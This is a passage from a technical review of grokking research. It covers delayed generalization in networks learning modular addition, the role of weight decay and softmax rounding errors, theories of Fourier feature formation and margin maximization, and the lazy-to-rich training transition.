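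Accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose together, with no delay before generalization. Over ten seeds each, the network generalized after an average of 2,480 epochs without weight decay and 2,400 with it, while ordinary transformers at the same learning rate needed about 54,000. For modular multiplication, the figures were about 2,200 epochs for the faster networks and 28,000 for ordinary transformers. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the scores preserved more than 99% accuracy, so the faster networks still relied on a few frequencies.

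Yildirim explains the result with a formula from concurrent work by Truong and colleagues. It states that the delay under weight decay is proportional to

(1/γ) × log(squared norm of the memorizing solution / squared norm of the generalizing solution),

where γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. Halving the rate should double the delay, and if the two norms are equal there should be no delay. Yildirim argues that the sphere prevents memorizing solutions with a large norm and so closes the gap. But the sphere fixes the length of the vectors that pass through the network, not the size of its weights, so this step is an inference.

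Yildirim's own control experiment shows that restricting vectors to a sphere doesn't prevent memorization. On the permutations of five objects, networks with fixed-length vectors reached 100% accuracy on the 4,320 training pairs, but none of the 20 runs generalized within 100,000 epochs. Eight of ten ordinary networks generalized, after about 40,000 epochs on average. Yildirim also removed the delay on addition without fixing any lengths, by replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones. With this change and weight decay, all ten networks generalized without delay. The results better fit a simpler explanation, that both changes make the generalizing circuit for addition quicker to learn. In the simulation of Varma and colleagues, removing the difference in learning speed also removed the delay.

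### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay grokked on all three seeds, at rates of both 0.2 and 0.5. Networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not grok at any of the three strengths tested. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier algorithm requires, while the absolute penalty concentrates it in a few.

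Two counterexamples use squared error instead of the usual loss. Gromov's network with one hidden layer grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularization. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024), on addition modulo 23 with 90% of the pairs in training. The norm of the weights rose during grokking. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training instead.

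The rising norm is harder to reconcile with the efficiency theory than the missing weight decay. Squared error compares each score with a fixed target, so a memorizing and a generalizing solution must produce the same scores on the training pairs. If the norm is larger at the end, the generalizing solution seems to be less efficient. This is not certain, because without weight decay nothing removes the old memorizing weights, and the final norm may include both solutions. The training set is also very small, about 476 pairs. Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even the full table may be below the critical size. In that case the generalizing solution would in fact be less efficient, and efficiency could not explain why the network ended up with it.

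### Rounding errors in the softmax

The way computers round numbers partly explains the failures without weight decay. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities in the usual loss, divides by a sum of exponentials. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that without regularization, rounding errors corrupt this sum. In the standard 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding less than half that gap, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. A wrong answer whose score trails the right one by 17 contributes only e⁻¹⁷, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, relative to the right answer, so rounding removes it from the sum. If this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient on the right answer's score. The researchers call this Softmax Collapse.

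Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and tracked the share of training pairs with a collapsed softmax. When the training set was large enough, the networks began to generalize but stopped improving when the collapse set in. Calculating the softmax in 64 bits delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while using 16 bits made the collapse happen earlier. With 40% of the table in training, the collapse came before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. To test whether the collapse was the cause, they took a network that was starting to generalize and cut off the gradient for the right answers at epoch 6,000. The network stopped improving in much the same way.

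They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change and no regularization, the previously stuck networks trained on 40% of the table grokked, while the norm of their weights increased substantially. Their output weights were also sparse in the Fourier basis, although the researchers call this check superficial. This sparsity suggests that a network can arrive at a few key frequencies without weight decay to remove the others.

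Scores become this large because of the pressure that Varma and colleagues describe. After the network has fitted the training pairs, most of the gradient points along the weights' current direction, which raises all the scores and lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the updates and this direction in the output layers, where 1 would mean that the two were parallel. They then designed an optimizer that removes this part of the gradient. With g for the gradient and θ for the list of all weights, it uses

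g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ

in place of g. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. The researchers conclude that weight decay works mainly by pulling against the same direction, and that the delay is the time a network spends scaling up its scores before that stops paying off.

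This account also explains why squared error is different. A score that is too large misses its target, so scaling up the scores doesn't keep lowering the loss. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize with squared error in the same settings. Squared error doesn't use a softmax, so rounding errors in the softmax can't be the only reason networks fail to generalize without regularization.

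Even for the failures that involve the softmax, their account leaves open why some networks grok with it and no weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' first division run. Prieto and colleagues suspect that sudden spikes in the training loss, which occur with optimizers that rescale their own steps, push a network out of the collapse. Nanda and colleagues caused such spikes by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, which supports the link to rounding. They also saw many networks grok without spikes, but those networks had weight decay or other regularization.

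### Weight decay as one cause among several

These cases refute the claims that grokking needs weight decay and that the norm of the weights has to fall. They don't refute the claim that the two circuits compete under weight decay, because none of them tests it. Varma and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments on efficiency and ungrokking, and neither rounding errors nor the scaling of scores explains why a network that already generalizes would go back to memorizing when it continues training on only part of its data.

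The two accounts of weight decay also overlap. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has its own regularizing effect in addition to that of weight decay, and both they and Prieto and colleagues cite a result by Lyu and Li. Lyu and Li showed that in a broad class of networks trained with the softmax loss, continued training after a perfect fit increases the margin relative to the size of the weights. A large margin from small weights is nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. On this reading, training in exact arithmetic would favour the efficient circuit even while the weights grow, and weight decay would speed up the process and keep rounding errors from stopping it. The result doesn't cover squared error, so it doesn't explain grokking in the networks of Gromov and of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues.

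The efficiency theory also assumes that the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, and Varma and colleagues list the reason for this among the open questions. They can't explain why the time to generalization rises so steeply as the training set shrinks, either. Efficiency can explain which circuit a network ends up using, but the time it takes to generalize depends on how training builds the generalizing circuit.

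## Why training produces Fourier features

The efficiency theory doesn't explain why the generalizing circuit consists of waves, or how gradient descent finds it among all the weights that fit the training pairs. Some theorists have derived the weights a trained network should have and compared them with the weights of real trained networks. Others have followed the weights from the start of training. Most replaced the transformer with a one-hidden-layer network that has no attention and whose neurons square their inputs, because squares keep the algebra exact.

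### Weights written down by hand

Gromov found a formula for weights that solve modular addition without any training. His network has separate input weights for a and b, and each neuron has one frequency k and three phases. Its weight for the first number is cos(w_k a + φ_a), its weight for the second is cos(w_k b + φ_b), and its weight to the score of candidate c is cos(w_k c + φ_c). The neurons together cover all the frequencies. The phases are random, except that they satisfy one condition:

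φ_a + φ_b = φ_c.

To see what the condition does, write A for w_k a + φ_a and B for w_k b + φ_b. The neuron adds cos A and cos B and squares the result:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

Only the last term depends on a + b. The output weight turns it into two waves:

cos(A + B) cos(w_k c + φ_c) = ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c) + φ_a + φ_b − φ_c) + ½ cos(w_k(a + b + c) + φ_a + φ_b + φ_c).

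Under the condition, the phases cancel in the wave with a + b − c, leaving ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the wave that the algorithm needs. The wave with a + b + c keeps a random phase, as do the seven waves from the other four terms.

The network then adds up the outputs of its N neurons. For the right answer, every surviving wave is at its peak, so they contribute N/2. For a wrong answer, the surviving waves cancel across the frequencies. The eight unwanted waves per neuron have random phases, so they mostly cancel, and by a rough calculation their total is about √N. With 100 neurons, the right answer gets 50 from the surviving waves, against about 10 from the unwanted ones. With 10,000 neurons, it gets 5,000 against about 100. The solution is therefore approximate, and it improves as the network gets wider.

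The same formula for the weights also works for any task of the form f(a) + g(b), such as a² + b², if f(a) and g(b) replace a and b inside the cosines. Gromov's networks could also learn multiplication, but he found no such formula for it.

Networks trained modulo 97 come close to this solution. Gromov measured φ_a + φ_b − φ_c in the neurons of networks trained with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and the values clustered tightly around zero, more tightly with AdamW. However, the trained weights were less concentrated on single frequencies than the constructed ones. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons for perfect accuracy. Gromov attributes this to the optimizer's ability to adjust individual phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random phases. His formula describes the kind of solution that training finds, but does not explain why training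 finds it.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer a reason why training produces Fourier features. They define a network's margin as the smallest difference, across all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. A network can increase its margin by scaling up its weights, so a fair comparison between networks has to fix the total size of the weights.

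Their measure of size is the L2,3 norm, which takes the norm of each neuron's weights (input and output weights together), cubes it, adds up the cubes over all neurons and takes the cube root. The cube matches the network because a neuron that squares its input has one layer of weights inside the square and one outside, so doubling all its weights multiplies its contribution to the scores by 2² × 2 = 8. A neuron's contribution therefore grows in proportion to its share of the fixed sum of cubes, and strength can move from one neuron to another without changing the norm.

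Morwani and colleagues proved what networks with the largest possible margin look like for any prime p above 2, provided the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the data are the full addition table. That margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)), or about 0.00046 for p = 71. In every such network, each neuron's input and output weights are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

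The proof first replaces the highest wrong score by the average of all the wrong scores. This makes the problem easier because the average margin is a plain sum over neurons, so each neuron can be optimized separately. For one neuron, the average margin is

2 / ((p − 1)p²) × the sum over all non-zero frequencies j of û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of its weights for a, for b and for the candidates. Each frequency contributes a product of three sizes, which rewards concentration. A neuron of fixed length that puts everything into one frequency gets some value, say 1. If it divides itself equally between two frequencies, each size shrinks by a factor of 0.707 and each product by 0.354, so the two together give only 0.707. A neuron with the best average margin therefore has a single frequency.

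The average margin is never smaller than the true margin, and the two are equal only if all the wrong answers get the same score. A network can achieve this by using all the frequencies with equal strength. In the earlier example modulo 7, every wrong answer scored −0.50 when all three frequencies were used. Conversely, a score that is high for the right answer and equal for all the others contains every frequency, so the best network must use them all. Morwani and colleagues construct such a network with eight neurons per frequency.

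Networks without Fourier features can also solve the task. Morwani and colleagues describe one that uses two neurons for each of the p² input pairs. When the inputs match a pair, one of its neurons computes (1 + 1)² and the other (1 − 1)². For all other inputs, the difference between the two neurons is zero. This network can store any table, including a random one, but its margin is smaller than that of a network with Fourier features.

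A theorem by Wei and colleagues provides the connection to training. It concerns networks that minimize the usual loss plus a penalty on the size of their weights. As the strength of the penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the minimizing network approaches the largest possible margin. The theorem does not prove that gradient descent finds this network, and the evidence that it does is experimental. Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with squaring activations on addition modulo 71, using a penalty on the L2,3 norm. The margin rose to the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron ended with a single frequency. They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which is closer to common practice. In that network, a typical neuron's strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the sum of its squared input weights. Both networks used all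 the frequencies, each in roughly the same number of neurons.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. Their neurons raise their input to the power k, and the norm changes to match. Each neuron again uses one frequency, all frequencies are present, and each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its k input phases. The theorem requires 2^(2k−2) (p − 1) neurons, which quadruples with each additional number. For four numbers modulo 47 that is 2,944 neurons, the width of the network they trained to check the result. As predicted, each neuron used one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

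### Five frequencies or all of them

Nanda and colleagues' transformer doesn't fit the second part of the theorem, because it used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. A shortage of neurons probably isn't the cause, since the theorem requires 448 neurons for p = 113 and the transformer had 512.

The choice of loss explains why some networks use every frequency. Gromov used squared error, which compares the scores with a list that has a 1 for the right answer and 0 everywhere else. This list contains all frequencies in equal amounts, so a network that leaves any out can't match it. The usual loss has no fixed target and is low whenever the right answer scores well above the others, which a network can achieve with a few frequencies. But Morwani and colleagues also used the usual loss and still found every frequency, so some other difference must explain their result.

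The difference may come from how the scores grow with the size of the weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. In a network with one hidden layer of neurons that set negative values to zero, a frequency's contribution to the scores grows as the square of the size of its weights. A trainable embedding adds a third layer of weights, so the contribution grows as the cube. Suppose a network divides a fixed sum of squared weights, set to 1, equally among m frequencies. Each frequency then contributes 1/m with two layers of weights, but only 1/m^1.5 with three. The table shows the resulting margins modulo 113.

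| Frequencies used | Margin with two layers of weights | Margin with three layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| The five key frequencies | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

With two layers, using all the frequencies gives twice the margin of using five. With three layers, using five gives a margin about 60% larger than using all of them. This may be why a trainable embedding reduced the number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' networks.

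The calculation is crude and does not come from any of these papers. It treats each frequency as a separate unit and ignores the weights the network needs to cancel unwanted waves. It also compares only final margins, so it doesn't show that training would arrive at five frequencies rather than four or seven. Still, it removes the apparent conflict between the theorem and the transformer, because ordinary weight decay probably favors using fewer frequencies in a transformer, while the L2,3 norm does not.

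An experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with the L2,3 result. They built networks for addition modulo 23 with 128 squaring neurons of fixed strength and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. They fixed the strength of each neuron, not the sum of squared weights, so this comparison also gives no advantage to networks that use few frequencies.

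### How a neuron settles on one frequency

A theorem about the best final network doesn't describe how training reaches it. To study this, He and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer in which a and b share input weights. Sharing weights makes φ_a and φ_b the same phase φ, so Gromov's condition simplifies to requiring an output phase of 2φ. Yip and colleagues had found the same doubled phase in transformers.

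Their proofs assume that the neurons square their inputs, the weights start very close to zero, and the network trains on the full table in steps so small that training becomes a continuous flow. The proofs cover only the period when the weights are still small. All scores are then near zero, so the network gives each of the p candidates a probability of about 1/p, and the loss is almost exactly a constant minus the gap between the right answer's score and the average score. Early training therefore increases the same average margin that Morwani and colleagues used in their proof. Each neuron does so independently, because no neuron yet produces enough output to affect the others.

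Each neuron starts as a mixture of all the frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in its input weights, β the size of the wave in its output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the mismatch between the phase ψ that the output has and the phase 2φ that it should have. These quantities change at the following rates:

- α changes at the rate 2p α β cos D.
- β changes at the rate p α² cos D.
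- D changes at the rate −p (4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, which doesn't match its own equations for the two phases.)

The last equation pulls D toward zero from either side, so training itself produces the doubled phase. The other two equations make the waves grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above. Alignment comes early, before the waves have grown much. If α and β start out equal, the equations imply that

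sin D × R(2R² − 1)

stays constant, where R is β divided by its starting value. A mismatch of 90 degrees falls to about 6 degrees by the time β has grown by a factor of only 1.8.

Growth then speeds up because the rates depend on the sizes themselves, so a small early lead widens. If two aligned frequencies in the same neuron have output waves that start at 1 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, the smaller wave has reached only about 8 by the time the larger reaches 100. He and colleagues call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency a neuron ends up with. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. In their experiments with fully random weights, the winner usually had both a large starting size and a small mismatch.

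Different frequencies come to dominate different neurons, so a wide network ends up using all the frequencies. With 512 neurons and the 11 frequencies modulo 23, each frequency dominates about 46 neurons on average. This argument assumes that neurons don't affect each other. In a transformer, all the neurons read from one embedding, so a frequency that is weak in the embedding is weak for every neuron. The transformer can therefore lose frequencies that a network with one-hot inputs would keep.

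In Gromov's network, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c cancel because φ_a and φ_b are independent. When a and b share input weights, the two phases are equal, so they drop out of these waves, which then add up just as the useful wave does. He and colleagues calculated the scores of such a network with all frequencies and evenly spread phases, and found false peaks at the candidates 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1, and the right answer is 2. The network is still correct, and scaling up the scores can make the loss arbitrarily small.

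Real networks seldom square their inputs, but He and colleagues argue that the theory should carry over to neurons that set negative values to zero. They trained a network with such neurons, then replaced the function the neurons apply without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the exponential, but dropped to about 4%, which is chance modulo 23, with the cube or no nonlinearity at all. A neuron that sets negative values to zero computes half of x plus half of |x|. When the phases are evenly spread, the x parts cancel across neurons, leaving an even function, one that treats x and −x alike. The square is the simplest such function.

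The second reason concerns training. For a neuron with a single frequency k, a gradient step with the real activation function also pushes the weights slightly toward multiples of k, but the push toward the r-th multiple is only about 1/r² as strong. In experiments, the input weights developed small waves at three and five times the main frequency, and the output weights developed them at two and three times. Single frequencies are therefore only approximately stable in ordinary networks.

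The theory describes practice less well for squaring neurons themselves. He and colleagues report that training with them was often unstable because the few neurons with the best starting phases grew so fast that they dominated the output. This is the same effect as the lottery within a neuron, but it occurs between neurons.

### The order in which frequencies appear

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) follow training past its first stage to predict when a network learns each frequency. They also assume squaring neurons, starting weights close to zero and training on the full table, but they use squared error. Their inputs are more general than one-hot vectors. A list x of p values represents 0, and the same list shifted by a places represents a. The network has to produce the list for a + b. If x has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, this is the usual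 task.

In this account, all neurons begin dormant, with weights too small to influence the output. A dormant neuron rotates toward the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error, while its length grows slowly and the loss barely changes. It becomes active once it is long enough to affect the output. The active neurons then quickly reduce the error as far as they can, the loss drops, and the neurons still dormant align with the error that is left. Training therefore alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss.

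For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues proved that the best direction for a dormant neuron consists of three cosines at the frequency with the largest size in x, with phases that satisfy a version of Gromov's condition. Once at least six neurons have activated at this frequency, they can fit it completely. The remaining error has the same form as before but without that frequency, so the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of size.

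The wait before a new frequency appears has a lower bound proportional to p^1.5 divided by the cube of the frequency's size, so halving the size makes the bound eight times as large. In a test of the theory, 18 neurons were trained modulo 20 on a list made of three cosines, with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, using six neurons for each, and a simulation of the alternating process closely matched the loss. The loss that a frequency accounts for is proportional to its squared size, so the first drop should remove 76% of the loss.

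The theorem's claim that a dormant neuron could settle only in the best direction looks too strong. A frequency's contribution grows as the cube of its share of the neuron, so a neuron almost entirely at a weaker frequency would lose more by giving up a little of that frequency than it would gain from a little of the stronger one. Such a neuron should stay at that frequency, as in the lottery of He and colleagues. The predicted order still holds, because neurons at weaker frequencies take longer to become active.

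For ordinary one-hot inputs, the theory predicts no order among the frequencies, because the Fourier transform of a list with a single 1 has the same magnitude at every frequency. The random starting weights must then determine which frequencies the network learns. This agrees with the finding that transformers trained from different starting weights end up with different key frequencies.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs of numbers to longer sequences and from addition to any finite group. The network receives a sequence of group elements and has to predict their combined result. They proved that a network with one hidden layer and starting weights close to zero learns the group's blocks (its irreducible representations) one at a time, in an order that again depends on how strongly each block appears in the input encoding. For addition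 modulo p, the blocks correspond to the frequencies.

The number of neurons such a network needs to learn the task perfectly grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, much like the width in the theorem of Li and colleagues. Deeper networks avoid this by combining elements in steps. The researchers constructed a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and needs k steps for k elements, and a multilayer network that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel and needs only about log k layers. These constructions show that depth can help, but not that training would find these solutions.

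### From features to the delay

The proofs explain why Fourier features form but not why generalization is delayed, because almost all of them assume that the network trains on the full table. With no unseen pairs, there can be no gap between training and test accuracy. Kunin and colleagues do predict plateaus, but the training loss is still high during them, unlike in the delay before generalization.

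| Work | Main assumptions | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Squaring neurons, weights set by formula | That single-frequency neurons can add |
| Morwani and colleagues | Squaring neurons, full table, vanishing penalty on the L2,3 norm | Why the best final network uses waves, and all frequencies |
| Li and colleagues | The same, with powers in place of squares | The same for sums of several numbers |
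| He and colleagues, proofs | Squaring neurons, full table, tiny starting weights, early training | Why each neuron settles on one frequency and a doubled phase |
| Kunin and colleagues | Squaring neurons, full table, tiny starting weights, squared error | The order in which frequencies appear |
| Marchetti and colleagues | One hidden layer, starting weights close to zero | The same for sequences and other groups |

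The margin argument doesn't automatically apply to a partial addition table. On a small enough training set, a network that memorizes the answers may well have a larger margin than one that uses Fourier features, which would fit the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that grokking weakened as they added more numbers to the sum, which they regard as a prediction of their analysis. But their theorem covers only the final network, so its connection to the delay in grokking is indirect.

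Gromov explains the delay by saying that once the training loss has reached a certain value, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features. His own networks behaved like this. The training loss fell slowly, then somewhat faster at the time of grokking, and the loss on unseen pairs peaked just before. But his explanation assumes, without showing, that other kinds of features can reduce the training loss only to that value.

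He et al. try to connect the Fourier features to the delay in generalization through experiments. They trained on 75% of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay and divided the run into three stages. In the first, the network memorizes the training pairs. All the frequencies in each neuron grow at different speeds, as in the lottery on the full table. Because some pairs are missing, the network learns a distorted version of the Fourier solution, with many weaker frequencies alongside the strongest one. In the second stage, the strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the weaker ones, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. In the third, from about step 10,000, the loss gradient is almost zero, and weight decay alone slowly raises accuracy on unseen pairs to 100%.

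The network first memorized the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and it memorized those only afterwards.

Unlike the account in which two circuits compete, this one holds that the memorizing network already contains a rough version of the final solution and generalizes largely by cleaning it up. The two accounts may be compatible if the weaker frequencies store the individual answers. The evidence for the cleanup is that neurons become more concentrated on single frequencies as the loss on unseen pairs falls, while the norm of the weights is still growing. The decisive experiment would be to delete the weaker frequencies at the end of memorization and see whether the network generalizes at once.

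The run is also a mild case of grokking. Because a and b share their input weights, the network already got about 70% of the held-out pairs correct once it had memorized the training set, which contained those pairs in reverse order. By a rough count, the delay affected only the 40 or so pairs that were new to the network in both orders. The sequence seems to be different in Gromov's larger networks. He saw no periodic structure in the weights during overfitting, although his measure of concentration rose slowly from the start.

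In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), Tian aims to cover both questions with one framework. He et al. summarize it as three stages, which they say resemble their own: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. Tian's framework therefore starts with a period in which the network's internal features hardly change, rather than with a neuron already turning toward a frequency.

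## The transition from lazy to rich training

A network's internal features hardly change during lazy training, whereas in rich training they change to suit the task. This distinction predates research on grokking. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, the main tool for studying lazy training, in 2018, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach analysed lazy training in 2019. Several groups have since proposed that grokking is a late switch from lazy to rich training. In their account, a lazy network fits its training pairs in a way that is useless for unseen pairs, and it generalizes only once its features begin to change.

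### The linear approximation

A network's output f(w, x) depends on its weights w and its input x. While the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is nearly a straight-line function of them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) has one entry per weight, which measures how strongly the output at x responds to a small change in that weight. These entries serve as the network's features. In lazy training they keep their starting values, and the network learns only how much to use each one.

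The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how training on the input x′ changes the network's output at x. Suppose the output at x′ is too low by e, and the loss is half the squared error. A gradient step with learning rate η then raises the output at x by about η e K(x, x′). In lazy training the kernel stays fixed, so the initial weights determine how the network generalizes from one input to another.

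The straight-line approximation is accurate when the output scale is large, as a network with a single weight w illustrates. Suppose its output is s(w² − 1), where s is the output scale, the weight starts at 1, and the target output is 1. With s = 1, the approximation 2s(w − 1) reaches the target at w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25. With s = 100, it reaches the target at w = 1.005, where the true output is 1.0025. The larger scale lets the network reach its target with a much smaller change in the weight, so the output's gradient changes by only a small fraction.

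*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways to make a network lazy: making it very wide, starting it with large weights or shrinking the targets.

### What a lazy network can learn

A lazy network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs, so it can still represent curved functions and fit complicated training data. Which functions it learns easily depends on the kernel's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of outputs over the inputs that the kernel only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A lazy network learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and from few examples, but it needs far more data to learn the others.

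A lazy network needs about D^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D variables. A network that adapts its features can learn some of these polynomials from about D examples. For a quadratic in 100 variables, the lazy network needs 10,000 examples and the other needs 100, ignoring constants. Sparse parities are similarly hard for a lazy network, which needs on the order of 50³, or 125,000, examples to find three relevant bits among 50. When the number of examples is between what a lazy network needs and what a feature-learning network needs, a network can generalize only by learning features, and one that starts out lazy should generalize late.

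### A model with two controls

Kumar and colleagues built a small model in which they could vary the laziness of the network and the difficulty of the task separately. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is ½(β · x)², where β is a hidden direction. The network has N neurons and computes

f(x) = (s/N) × the sum of φ(w_i · x) over all neurons, with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Training changes only the input weights w_i, by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The output scale s controls laziness, and ε controls alignment, which is how well the starting kernel matches the target.

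In a wide network, the starting kernel is x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text gives 2ε/D², which doesn't match the kernel.) With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the linear eigenvalue is 200 times the quadratic one. A lazy network therefore tends to fit the data with linear functions, although the target has no linear component.

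The test loss splits into three parts that show this happening. Write w̄ for the average of the neurons' weight vectors and M for the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, which hold the products of each neuron's weights. Then the test loss is

¼(|β|²/D − sε Tr M/D)² + |sεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + s²|w̄|²/D,

where Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The first part is the error in the overall size of the weights. The second is the misalignment between the weights and the hidden direction, and the third is the strength of the network's linear component. In a run that grokked, the test loss first rose because the linear component grew. Misalignment began to fall only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test loss fell with it.

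Raising the output scale lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed grokking. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, but the network ended with a lower test loss. Poor starting features forced it to learn better ones, whereas a network with fairly good starting features could get by without changing them much. Kumar and colleagues conclude that delayed generalization needs three conditions:

- The starting kernel's main eigenvectors must match the task poorly.
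- The training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network must start out lazy.

A comparison of training set sizes illustrates the second condition. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 there was no real gap between training and test loss.

Another experiment isolated the first condition by changing only the training targets, keeping the inputs, network design and output scale the same. It used the eigenvectors of the starting kernel as targets, in descending order of eigenvalue. The network learned the first eigenvector without delay, grokked on the 70th and failed to generalize on the 100th. This is good evidence that alignment matters.

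### Images and transformers

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark made networks grok on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those large weights and eliminated grokking by lowering the output scale. In two-layer networks, they found that multiplying the starting weights by a factor σ has about the same effect as multiplying the output scale by σ². They conclude that large starting weights cause grokking by making the network lazy, not because generalizing solutions always have small weights.

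They also trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, with the same loss and optimizer, and varied its output scale. The grokking delay vanished at a scale of 0.15 and grew longer at larger scales. Raising weight decay shortened it. With an output scale of 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and also raising the output scale to 1.4 brought it back.

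The result shows that output scale controls the delay, but not that lazy training is the reason. A transformer with a low output scale needs larger weights to produce the same scores, and weight decay penalizes those weights more. The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues could therefore also explain why the balance between memorizing and generalizing changes. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the transformer's features stay fixed while it memorizes.

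A third test, on networks that learn to imitate another network, provides weaker evidence than it appears to. These networks output numbers instead of choosing among answers, so the researchers counted an output as correct if it fell within 0.001 of the target. Accuracy rose late with this cut-off, but the delay disappeared with others, and the training and test losses fell together throughout. Kumar and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should look for grokking in the loss.

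### Weights that shrink before the switch

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a formula for when the switch to rich training happens in networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay, a time that Kumar and colleagues didn't calculate. The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by c^L. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, L is 2.

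Suppose the starting weights are S times some fixed list of weights, where S is large, and the network's initial output is zero. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights to about S e^(−λt) times that list after time t. Their direction hardly changes, because the large weights let tiny changes in direction fit the training data. The factor (S e^(−λt))^L plays the part of the output scale. The network stays lazy as long as this factor is large, and S e^(−λt) falls to 1 at

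t = (ln S)/λ.

With S = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the switch comes at a time of about 46,000, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Weight decay can thus shrink the weights a great deal without ending lazy training, even though standard theory defines lazy training as training in which the weights barely move.

The proof also explains why the switch is sharp. For any small fraction c, if S is large enough, the network still makes the same predictions as a kernel learner at time (1 − c)(ln S)/λ. Before time (1 + c)(ln S)/λ, its weights come close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin relative to the weight norm. A direction can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin.

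Lyu and colleagues tested how the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay affect learning of addition modulo 97. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table, using plain gradient descent and weak weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps and generalized after about ten times as many. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

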